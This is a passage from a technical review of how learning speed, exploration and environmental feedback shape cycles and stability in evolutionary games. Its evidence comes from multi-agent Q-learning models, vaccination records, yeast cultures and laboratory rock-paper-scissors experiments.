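D is the long-run advantage of cooperating, and η is the strength of exploration, which comes from a bonus for varying one's choices. Near a steady mix, the equation is the same as the logit equation apart from the unit of time, with D in place of g and 1/η in place of β. When η = 0, it is the replicator equation. The term −ηz acts much like the memory loss in Galla's model, because it makes past advantages fade at rate η.

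Geng and colleagues prove that without exploration no steady mix can attract the players. Like the Bendixson–Dulac test earlier, their proof follows a patch of neighbouring states as it moves. If players care only about immediate rewards, a player's own habits do not change which of its actions earns a higher reward against a given opponent. The habits therefore neither reinforce nor damp themselves, and the patch's volume in log-odds stays constant. If players also care about future rewards, a weighted volume stays constant instead, with weights that stay between fixed positive limits. In both cases the patch cannot shrink onto a steady mix, because it would lose all its volume. Pure strategies can still attract players because they lie infinitely far away in log-odds.

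Exploration shrinks every patch at a rate of η for each independent probability. A steady mix is stable exactly when η exceeds the fastest rate at which the players' reactions to each other amplify a small disturbance. Geng and colleagues tested this in a version of matching pennies with two states. Matching coins rewards the first player in one state and the second player in the other, and the state switches whenever the first player shows heads. Without exploration, players who ignore the future keep cycling forever, and players with γ = 0.95 behave chaotically, with tiny differences in their starting strategies growing until their paths are unrelated. With η = 0.1, all ten simulated paths at γ = 0.95 settled at an even mix.

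These oscillations arise from feedback between each player and an opponent who learns at the same speed. They do not come from learning that is fast relative to the environment, since the state can switch every round and the players need millions of rounds to change their habits.

In the prisoner's dilemma of Geng and colleagues, exploration removes a trap and not a cycle. Cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other player 5. If either player defects, the environment becomes degraded and nobody earns anything until it recovers, which happens with a probability of 5% per round. With γ = 0.9, the long-run advantage of cooperating is positive once the other player, who behaves the same way, cooperates more than 48% of the time. The equations for two players with equal habits give these outcomes:

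| Exploration η | How often players cooperate in the good state |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 13% or nearly always, depending on the start |
| 1.5 | nearly always, from every start |
| 3 | about 52% or nearly always, depending on the start |
| 5.5 | about 51% |

The defecting outcome disappears at an η of about 0.89. Beyond that point, players try cooperation often enough to raise its value for each other, and this reinforces itself until both cooperate. Paarporn's moderately sensitive players escape a ruined resource in the same way. Too much exploration undoes the benefit because it also weakens the preference for cooperating.

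### Learners who update only what they try

In the actor-critic model, the critic has accurate values for both actions, including one that a player rarely chooses. A simpler learner's estimate of that action's value may be badly outdated. *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning* (Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss, 2025) studies two such learners in the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, without a shared resource.

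Each learner uses Q-learning. It keeps one estimated value for cooperating and one for defecting, and chooses between them by the logit rule with β = 1. After every round, it moves the value of the action it took 1% of the way toward a target equal to the payoff received plus γ times the higher of its two estimates. The other value stays the same.

Earlier mathematical models of Q-learning assumed that both Q-values change in every round. They predict that the players settle within a few hundred rounds at about 23% cooperation, whatever the discount factor γ. When Goll and colleagues ran the actual algorithm at γ = 0.8, the players instead ended up oscillating indefinitely. In one run, which started with cooperation probabilities of 90% and 70%, the players seemed to agree on mutual cooperation for about two million rounds, then went through a phase of mostly one-sided defection before the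 oscillation began. A run that started near 50% reached the oscillation after about 70,000 rounds.

The long cooperation is not an equilibrium, but it lasts because the players take a very long time to learn that defecting yields more. While both cooperate, the value of cooperating climbs toward its discounted total of 15, but the value of defecting hardly changes because they rarely defect. Once the gap between the values reaches 10, a player defects only about once in 22,000 rounds, and each defection corrects only 1% of the error. An exploiter would meet little resistance during this time. When Goll and colleagues gave both actions a very high initial value, so that the learners tried each and got less than they expected, the cooperative phase did not occur.

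The oscillation also comes from outdated values. Suppose player A has been defecting almost all the time and player B starts to cooperate more. Both of A's actions are now worth more, but only A's value for defecting rises quickly, because that is the action being updated. A therefore cooperates even less, which lowers what B can earn. B's value for defecting falls until cooperating looks almost as good, so B cooperates more. The two players then swap roles, and the process repeats.

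Giving more weight to future payoffs (a higher γ) makes this worse. A rise of 1 in a player's best payoff raises the targets of both actions by an extra γ/(1 − γ), which is 0 at γ = 0 and 4 at γ = 0.8. This extra amount doesn't affect behaviour once both values have caught up, but until then it looks like an advantage for the frequently chosen action. In Goll and colleagues' deterministic model, which updates each action's value in proportion to how often the player chooses it, the steady state is 23% for every γ but becomes unstable at a γ of about 0.75, where a stable limit cycle appears.

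The cycle disappears when players collect a large batch of rounds before each update and try both actions within it. In Galla's model, large batches also stabilized learning, but by removing sampling noise. In this model, they remove a difference in update speed that would cause cycles even without noise.

*An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Hua and Liu, 2026) simulates 1,000 Q-learners on a network, using the payoffs of the first section's fishery and the shared resource of Weitz and colleagues. Imitators with the same payoffs and resource cycle forever. The Q-learners, who ignore the future and choose by the logit rule with β = 2, oscillate a few times and then settle at an intermediate state, as expected when a population without self-reinforcement explores.

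The population settled at three environmental speeds, but not when the environment was 20 times faster than the fastest of them. At that speed, when few players cooperated at the start, the first round's loss exceeded what was left of the resource, which stayed at zero even though cooperation rose afterwards. A very fast environment can therefore do harm when it changes in large steps. Slower environments gave the learners time to react, which also helped when cooperation had a higher payoff in a rich environment than in a poor one. In that game, only the slowest of four environments led to high cooperation and a rich resource.

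### When each relationship has its own environment

In the models so far, the whole population shares one environment. *Evolutionary games on networks with negative edge-based environmental feedback* (Betz, Fu and Masuda, 2026) instead gives each pair of neighbours in a network its own environment, either rich or poor. Defecting gives the higher payoff in a rich environment, and cooperating does in a poor one. With the probabilities used in the paper, the environment is rich in the long run about 73% of the time between two cooperators, 44% between a cooperator and a defector, and 30% between two defectors. Each pair's environment therefore returns to a long-run level that depends on the two players' strategies.

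At every step, one of two things happens. With probability ω, a random player's relationships update their environments. Otherwise, a random player compares payoffs with a neighbour and copies by the Fermi rule with sensitivity β, which Betz and colleagues call the strength of selection. If selection is weak, strategies change at a speed proportional to β(1 − ω) and environments at a speed proportional to ω. The speed ratio is then proportional to:

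ω/[β(1 − ω)]

Betz and colleagues calculated the stability of the steady mix in a fully connected population. In the plane of ω and β, disturbances die out on the side of a Hopf curve where the environment updates more often, and grow on the other side. The curve shifts toward larger ω as β increases, so a population under stronger selection needs faster environmental updating to remain stable. This agrees with the formula above and with the effect of β under non-linear copying, although they mapped the curve for only one set of payoffs and updating probabilities.

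They simulated points on both sides of it:

| Environmental updating ω | Selection β | Calculation for a fully connected population | Simulation with 1,000 fully connected players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | large limit cycle | one strategy dies out within about one cycle |
| 0.15 | 4 | limit cycle | continuing oscillation |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | damped oscillation | irregular fluctuations that do not fade |

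The extinction in the first row is the kind that very fast learning causes when nobody explores. The fluctuations in the last row resemble quasi-cycles.

Sparse networks suppress the cycles. When Betz and colleagues gave 10,000 players only four neighbours each, the population settled at about 57% cooperators, even at ω = 0.05 and β = 5. A pair approximation, a set of equations that tracks neighbouring strategies together with the state of their relationship, also predicts this outcome. The evidence is less clear with ten neighbours at the same ω and β. The pair approximation predicts a lasting cycle, but the simulated oscillations fade. However, the simulated curve averages ten runs, which can hide cycles in the individual runs.

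## Evidence from vaccination records, microbes and laboratory games

A direct test of the speed claim would change only how fast a single population learns relative to how fast its environment changes, and check whether a steady mix of strategies gives way to a cycle. Research on vaccination, yeast and laboratory games supplies parts of such a test. British vaccination records fit a model in which cycles arise when parents imitate each other more readily, but researchers did not control how fast the parents learned. In yeast cultures, biologists can measure the environment every day. In the laboratory game, experimenters controlled how fast people could adjust, but the players had no environment to change.

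### A critical imitation rate for vaccination

Vaccination protects other people by making a disease rare, but the rarer the disease, the less a parent gains by vaccinating and the larger the side effects seem. In 2005 Chris Bauch combined this choice with a standard epidemic model. Chang, Piraveenan and Prokopenko (2019), in *The effects of imitation dynamics on vaccination behaviours in SIR-network model*, restate his equations:

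dS/dt = μ(1 − x) − βSI − μS

dI/dt = βSI − γI − μI

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)(ωI − 1)

S and I are the susceptible and infected shares of the population, and x is the share of parents who have their newborns vaccinated. Births and deaths occur at the same rate μ, β is the transmission rate here, and an infection lasts 1/γ on average. The last line is the replicator equation with a payoff advantage of ωI − 1 for vaccinating, so vaccination spreads when more than 1/ω of the population is infected. The responsiveness ω measures how strongly disease affects parents' choices, and κ measures how readily parents imitate each other.

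Chang and colleagues report that uptake settles when κ or ω is low and follows a stable limit cycle when they are high, with wider swings as either increases. The review *Statistical physics of vaccination* (2016) attributes the change to a Hopf bifurcation. The Jacobian, which now has three rows, gives the exact condition. The steady state is stable if (βI + μ)(γ + μ) is greater than μκωx(1 − x). Substituting the steady values of I and x leaves:

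κ < μ[R₀(1 − x) − 1]/x

R₀ = β/(γ + μ) is the number of people one case would infect if everyone were susceptible. For a measles-like disease, the review uses R₀ = 10, a one-week infection and a lifetime of 75 years. The critical imitation rate then depends on the steady uptake:

| Steady uptake | Critical κ, per year | Time for the odds of vaccinating to fall 63% with no disease around | Period at the threshold |
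|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.107 | 9 years | 3.8 years |
| 70% | 0.038 | 26 years | 5.3 years |
| 80% | 0.017 | 60 years | 7.5 years |

Imitation can be slow by everyday standards, but it has to be fast compared with births, which supply the susceptible children that the next epidemic needs. When parents are more responsive, steady vaccine uptake is higher, which lowers the critical rate.

The claim about speed therefore holds in this model, but through a different mechanism from the one in the worked example. As in the vaccination model of Della Marca and colleagues, there is no self-reinforcement, and the disease causes the instability. When vaccination falls, the number of susceptible people rises first and the number of infected people only later, so the correction can come late enough for the swings to grow. An environment with one changing quantity, like the fish stock, cannot lag that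 far behind.

The very low threshold at high uptake fits poorly with observed coverage, which has often been roughly constant for long periods outside vaccine scares. Some countries with voluntary vaccination have kept polio and diphtheria coverage very high. *Statistical physics of vaccination* describes an extension by Oraby and colleagues that can explain this stability by adding a social norm that rewards the majority's choice, much like the norm in the forest model. If the norm outweighs the perceived drawbacks of vaccinating, full vaccination becomes stable, and a population near full coverage stays there no matter how fast parents imitate each other.

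The result also depends on how parents judge side effects. Bauch assumed that they see a fixed risk per child. Della Marca and colleagues assumed that worry about side effects rises with uptake. In their model, the steady state is either stable at all imitation speeds or unstable only at intermediate ones.

### Two British vaccine scares

Bauch and Bhattacharyya (2012), in *Evolutionary Game Theory and Social Learning Can Determine How Vaccine Scares Unfold*, tested a model of this kind on records of vaccine coverage and reported cases in England and Wales, from 1971 to 1988 for pertussis (whooping cough) and from 1995 to 2009 for measles. Media reports of alleged harm from the whole-cell pertussis vaccine began in 1974, and similar reports about the measles-mumps-rubella (MMR) vaccine began in 1998. In both scares, coverage took four or five years to reach its lowest point. Pertussis coverage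 fell to 30% in 1978 and was back at 91% in 1992, according to *Social Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Driven by Vaccine Effectiveness and Beliefs* (2025).

Their behavioural equation, with V in place of their ω, is:

dx/dt = κx(1 − x)[L(t) − V(t)]

L is the number of reported cases. V is the perceived risk of the vaccine, expressed as the number of cases at which vaccinating and not vaccinating look equally risky. Nobody had measured how worried parents were, so Bauch and Bhattacharyya tried five shapes for V. The simplest jumps at the start of the scare and then declines in a straight line. The most flexible, with five adjustable parameters, rises, stays level and then falls.

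For each shape they compared four models: one with imitation and a response to disease, one with only imitation, one with only the response to disease, and one with neither, in which coverage follows perceived risk. They scored all 20 candidates with the AICc, a measure that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

The full model, with both parts, fitted well under every shape of the risk curve V. Models with only one part fitted poorly. The model with neither part did worse than the full model under the four simpler shapes, but beat it in three of four comparisons under the most flexible shape. Bauch and Bhattacharyya point out that a risk curve with enough free parameters can match any record. In the fourth comparison, which used the MMR data and an epidemic model in place of the reported cases, the full model with the simplest risk curve had the best score of all 20 combinations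 of model and curve. The model fitted randomly generated series less well than the real MMR record.

Forecasting was a harder test, and with pertussis data only up to 1977, the model predicted later coverage poorly. Once the data included the large epidemic of 1978, the model predicted both coverage and cases fairly well up to 1988, including small rises in coverage after each epidemic, though it put the first of these a year too early. For MMR, it made good forecasts only from 2005, after coverage had clearly begun to recover.

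The most relevant evidence on learning speed comes from the model without imitation, in which vaccination coverage responds immediately to disease. When Bauch and Bhattacharyya coupled this model to an epidemic, the combined system became unstable and produced much more irregular coverage than the real record. Imitation slows changes in coverage because both refusal and renewed trust have to spread from parent to parent. This agrees with the claim about learning speed, but the study compared two models fitted to data from the same parents rather than groups of parents who learned at different speeds.

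The records don't show a self-sustaining cycle either. The scares started with outside events, which the model represents through V. In the pertussis fit, coverage was close to a steady state before the scare and returned to it afterwards. The record therefore looks like one large disturbance that died away, with smaller fluctuations caused by epidemics.

Hysteresis, as discussed in *Social Imitation Dynamics of Vaccination Driven by Vaccine Effectiveness and Beliefs*, could also explain the slow recovery, as an alternative to slow imitation. Under hysteresis, uptake depends on its own past as well as on current risks, so a population that has fallen to low coverage may stay there even after the worry that caused the fall has passed. The social-norm model of Oraby and colleagues, which can have more than one stable state, fits British pertussis coverage and cases from 1967 to 2010 very well.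 A single fall and recovery cannot show whether parents were slow to change their minds or were held back by what other parents were doing.

### Yeast that spirals toward coexistence

In microbes, strategies spread through reproduction, and researchers can count every type. Budding yeast feeds on sucrose by releasing an enzyme, invertase, that splits it into simpler sugars. About 1% of those sugars stay with the cell that made them, and the rest drift away, where other cells eat them. Cells without the gene for invertase, SUC2, avoid the burden of making it and can live off cells that have the gene.

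In *Feedback between Population and Evolutionary Dynamics* (Sanchez and Gore, 2013), the environment is population density. When cells are sparse, little sugar is available and cooperators grow faster because they keep 1% of the sugar they produce. When cells are dense, sugar is plentiful and cheaters grow faster because they don't use resources to make the enzyme. Cheaters then spread, sugar production declines, and the population shrinks until cooperators have the advantage again.

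Sanchez and Gore grew 60 mixed cultures with different starting densities and shares of cooperators. Each day they let the cells grow for 23.5 hours, diluted them 667-fold into fresh medium, and counted both types by their fluorescent colours. After five days, or about 50 generations, the cultures had followed one of two paths:

- Cultures that began with enough cells spiralled toward a steady mix with about 58,000 cells per microlitre, 8.6% of them cooperators.
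- Cultures that began too sparse died out, even though the share of cooperators was rising.

Another 60 cultures, started near the steady mix and run for eight days, also followed spiral paths. Earlier experiments had reset the density at the start of each growth cycle, which removes the feedback. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* describes one such line of work, in which the two types usually converged to a stable coexistence.

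The spirals resemble the paths of the worked example above its critical speed ratio. Sanchez and Gore did not vary how fast the strains replaced each other relative to changes in density, so the experiment does not show whether faster selection would turn the inward spiral into a lasting cycle. The amount of growth that cells lose by making the enzyme would be natural to vary, because it affects how quickly cheaters spread, but changing it would also shift the steady mix.

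Noise is unlikely to have sustained large swings in these cultures. Each culture at the steady mix held about 11.6 million cells, and each dilution left about 17,000, of which some 1,500 were cooperators. Random sampling would change the number of cooperators by only 2% or 3% a day. But oscillations within a day could have gone unnoticed, because Sanchez and Gore counted the cells once a day, at the end of growth. In the model of *Equilibria and oscillations in cheat–cooperator dynamics*, the share of cheats can oscillate within each growth cycle when populations are repeatedly thinned and selection depends on density. Oscillations across growth cycles appear in that model only when there is randomness from small populations or from a small number of populations.

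Sanchez and Gore varied the speed of a change imposed from outside. They raised the daily dilution from 667-fold to 1,739-fold, which makes survival harder because fewer cells are left to restart growth. When they raised it in one step, only one of six mixed cultures survived. With an intermediate step of 1,333-fold lasting ten days, all six survived. Cultures made up only of cooperators survived both ways. The mixed cultures needed time to adjust to harsher conditions, and most collapsed without it. The experiment shows that the relative speed of change affects survival, but it provides no evidence about cycles.

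The loss of resilience was hard to see beforehand because mixed cultures were less than 10% smaller than cultures of pure cooperators. But a single day of 32,000-fold dilution killed all six mixed cultures and none of the six pure ones.

In *Eco-evolutionary feedbacks can rescue cooperation in microbial populations*, Moreno-Fenoll, Cavaliere and colleagues (2017) engineered bacteria that share a compound they need to survive a lethal stress. They found that the population crash caused by cheaters can also help cooperation persist when the bacteria are spatially constrained.

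### Rock-paper-scissors in continuous time

People adjust faster than yeast, and experimenters can control their adjustment speed in a laboratory. Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013), in *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, ran 11 sessions with groups of eight students. Each player chose a mixture of three strategies by clicking on a triangle, whose colours showed what every mixture would currently earn against the group's average mixture. Each period lasted three minutes.

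The games had the same equilibrium, with strategy shares of 25%, 25% and 50%, but different payoffs for winning and losing. Relative to a tie, players in the stable game gained much more by winning than they lost by losing, so under standard theory cycles should fade. In the unstable games they lost more by losing than they gained by winning, so cycles should persist. One unstable game also reversed the order in which the strategies beat each other, so its cycles should run the other way.

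Cason and colleagues compared four ways of adjusting:

| Treatment | How players adjusted |
|---|---|
| Slow | The mixture moved steadily toward the last click, taking 10 seconds to cross the triangle |
| Instant | The mixture changed as soon as the player clicked |
| Discrete, mixed | One mixture every 9 seconds |
| Discrete, pure | One pure strategy every 9 seconds |

Groups in the slow treatment cycled around the equilibrium ten to twelve times in the sample periods, in the predicted direction in all three games. Cycles were much more frequent and more jagged when adjustment was instant. In every treatment, cycles were wider in the unstable game than in the stable one. In the stable game they shrank over time but did not vanish, and the group average stayed about 0.1 away from the equilibrium.

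Earlier experiments with populations playing in separate rounds had reported no cycles, and Cason and colleagues found no clear rotation in the stable game when play was discrete. *A Comment on "Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game"* (2013) corrects two mathematical mistakes in the method for counting cycles and finds significant cycles in all the discrete treatments too.

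The game has no environment in the sense used so far. Payoffs depended only on what the eight players were doing at that moment, and nothing like a fish stock carried the effects of past play forward. Cycles are still possible because there are three strategies. In the continuous-time equations for this game, players move toward their preferred mixture at a rate a:

dx/dt = a[ψ(x) − x]

Here x stands for all three shares, and ψ is the logit choice rule with sensitivity λ. Doubling a doubles the speed of movement along the path but doesn't change whether the path spirals inward or outward. Speed can affect that only if something else has its own timescale.

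In the discrete version, that something is the interval between updates. Players close a fraction h of the gap to their preferred mixture before they see new information. In the stable game the equilibrium is stable only if:

h < 2(1 + 6λ) / [(1 + 6λ)² + 243λ²]

This gives a limit of 0.30 at λ = 0.2 and 0.10 at λ = 0.5, treating the logit equilibrium as the exact one. Players who react strongly (λ = 0.5) can move only a tenth of the way between updates before they start to overshoot. This critical speed arises without a changing environment, for the same reason that two highly sensitive learners overshoot in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

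Cason and colleagues ranked their treatments by effective step size, from slow to discrete with pure strategies, and the size of the cycles followed that ranking closely. They worked out this part of the theory only after collecting the data, so it is an after-the-fact explanation of the result. Still, the experiment comes closest to varying human learning speed, and faster adjustment pushed groups further from equilibrium.

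Step size may not explain the cycles that persisted in the slow treatment. In the continuous-time equations for the stable game, each swing should be less than about a tenth of the one before, whatever the value of λ. With only eight players, random differences among them could have kept the oscillations going, as in the quasi-cycles described earlier. Experiments with larger groups would help separate the two explanations.

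### Measuring how fast people learn

Estimating the speed ratio for real people requires knowing how fast they learn, but most records give only a combination of learning speed and sensitivity to payoffs. In the model of Bauch and Bhattacharyya, the fitted rate κ is the product of four quantities: how often parents compare their choices with those of other parents, how strongly a given difference in payoff makes them switch, how serious they think the disease is, and how likely they think infection is for a given number of cases. The model therefore produces the same curve if parents make comparisons twice as often but react half as strongly.

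Bauch and Bhattacharyya estimated that perceived vaccine risk rose 27-fold at the start of the pertussis vaccine scare (95% confidence interval 19 to 35) and about fourfold at the start of the MMR scare. With no disease around, the odds of vaccinating fall at a rate proportional to perceived risk, so parents who consult each other as often as before would abandon vaccination 27 times as fast. An observer who measured only the speed of the change might conclude that people had started to learn faster, when only the perceived risk had changed.

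Under proportional copying, the critical speed ratio depends only on the product κ, so a well-fitted κ is enough to tell which side of the threshold a population is on. The factors of κ have to be known separately to predict the size of random swings, or what happens under the logit and Fermi rules, where sensitivity and the frequency of revision have different effects. Surveys could help estimate some of these factors. Bauch and Bhattacharyya suggest asking people about perceived vaccine risk soon after a scare begins, which would leave one fewer unknown to fit.

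The laboratory game shows the same ambiguity in a controlled setting. Cycles in the slow treatment of the stable game took about 15 seconds. Near the equilibrium, the period depends on the product of a and λ:

period = 2π / (9√3 · aλ)

A group with sensitivity λ = 0.2 that closes 63% of the gap to its preferred mixture in about 7 seconds has a 15-second period, and so does a group with λ = 0.5 that takes about 19 seconds. In principle, the size of the cycle in the unstable game distinguishes the two groups, because it grows with λ but does not depend on the adjustment speed a. One could then estimate λ from the size and a from the period. In the experiment, however, the size also changed with the way players adjusted, so it does not measure λ alone.

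This problem does not arise with yeast, because a strain's payoff is its growth rate. The difference in growth rates determines how fast one strain replaces another, so there is no separate sensitivity to estimate. Biologists can measure that difference by growing the two strains together. Microbes are therefore well suited to looking for a critical speed ratio, since researchers can measure both speeds independently of any cycle.

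Experimenters could set one of the speeds directly by giving a group of people a shared resource on a screen and changing how quickly it responds. Group size would matter a great deal, because random swings are large in small groups. If eight players with the payoffs of the worked example each chose to cooperate or defect outright, the noise formula from the earlier section gives typical swings of about 19 percentage points at ε = 1, which is fifteen times the critical ratio. These swings are about as wide as the true limit cycle at ε = 0.063. Letting players choose mixtures, as Cason and colleagues did, would remove much of this noise, because a nearly indifferent player could make a small adjustment instead of switching completely.
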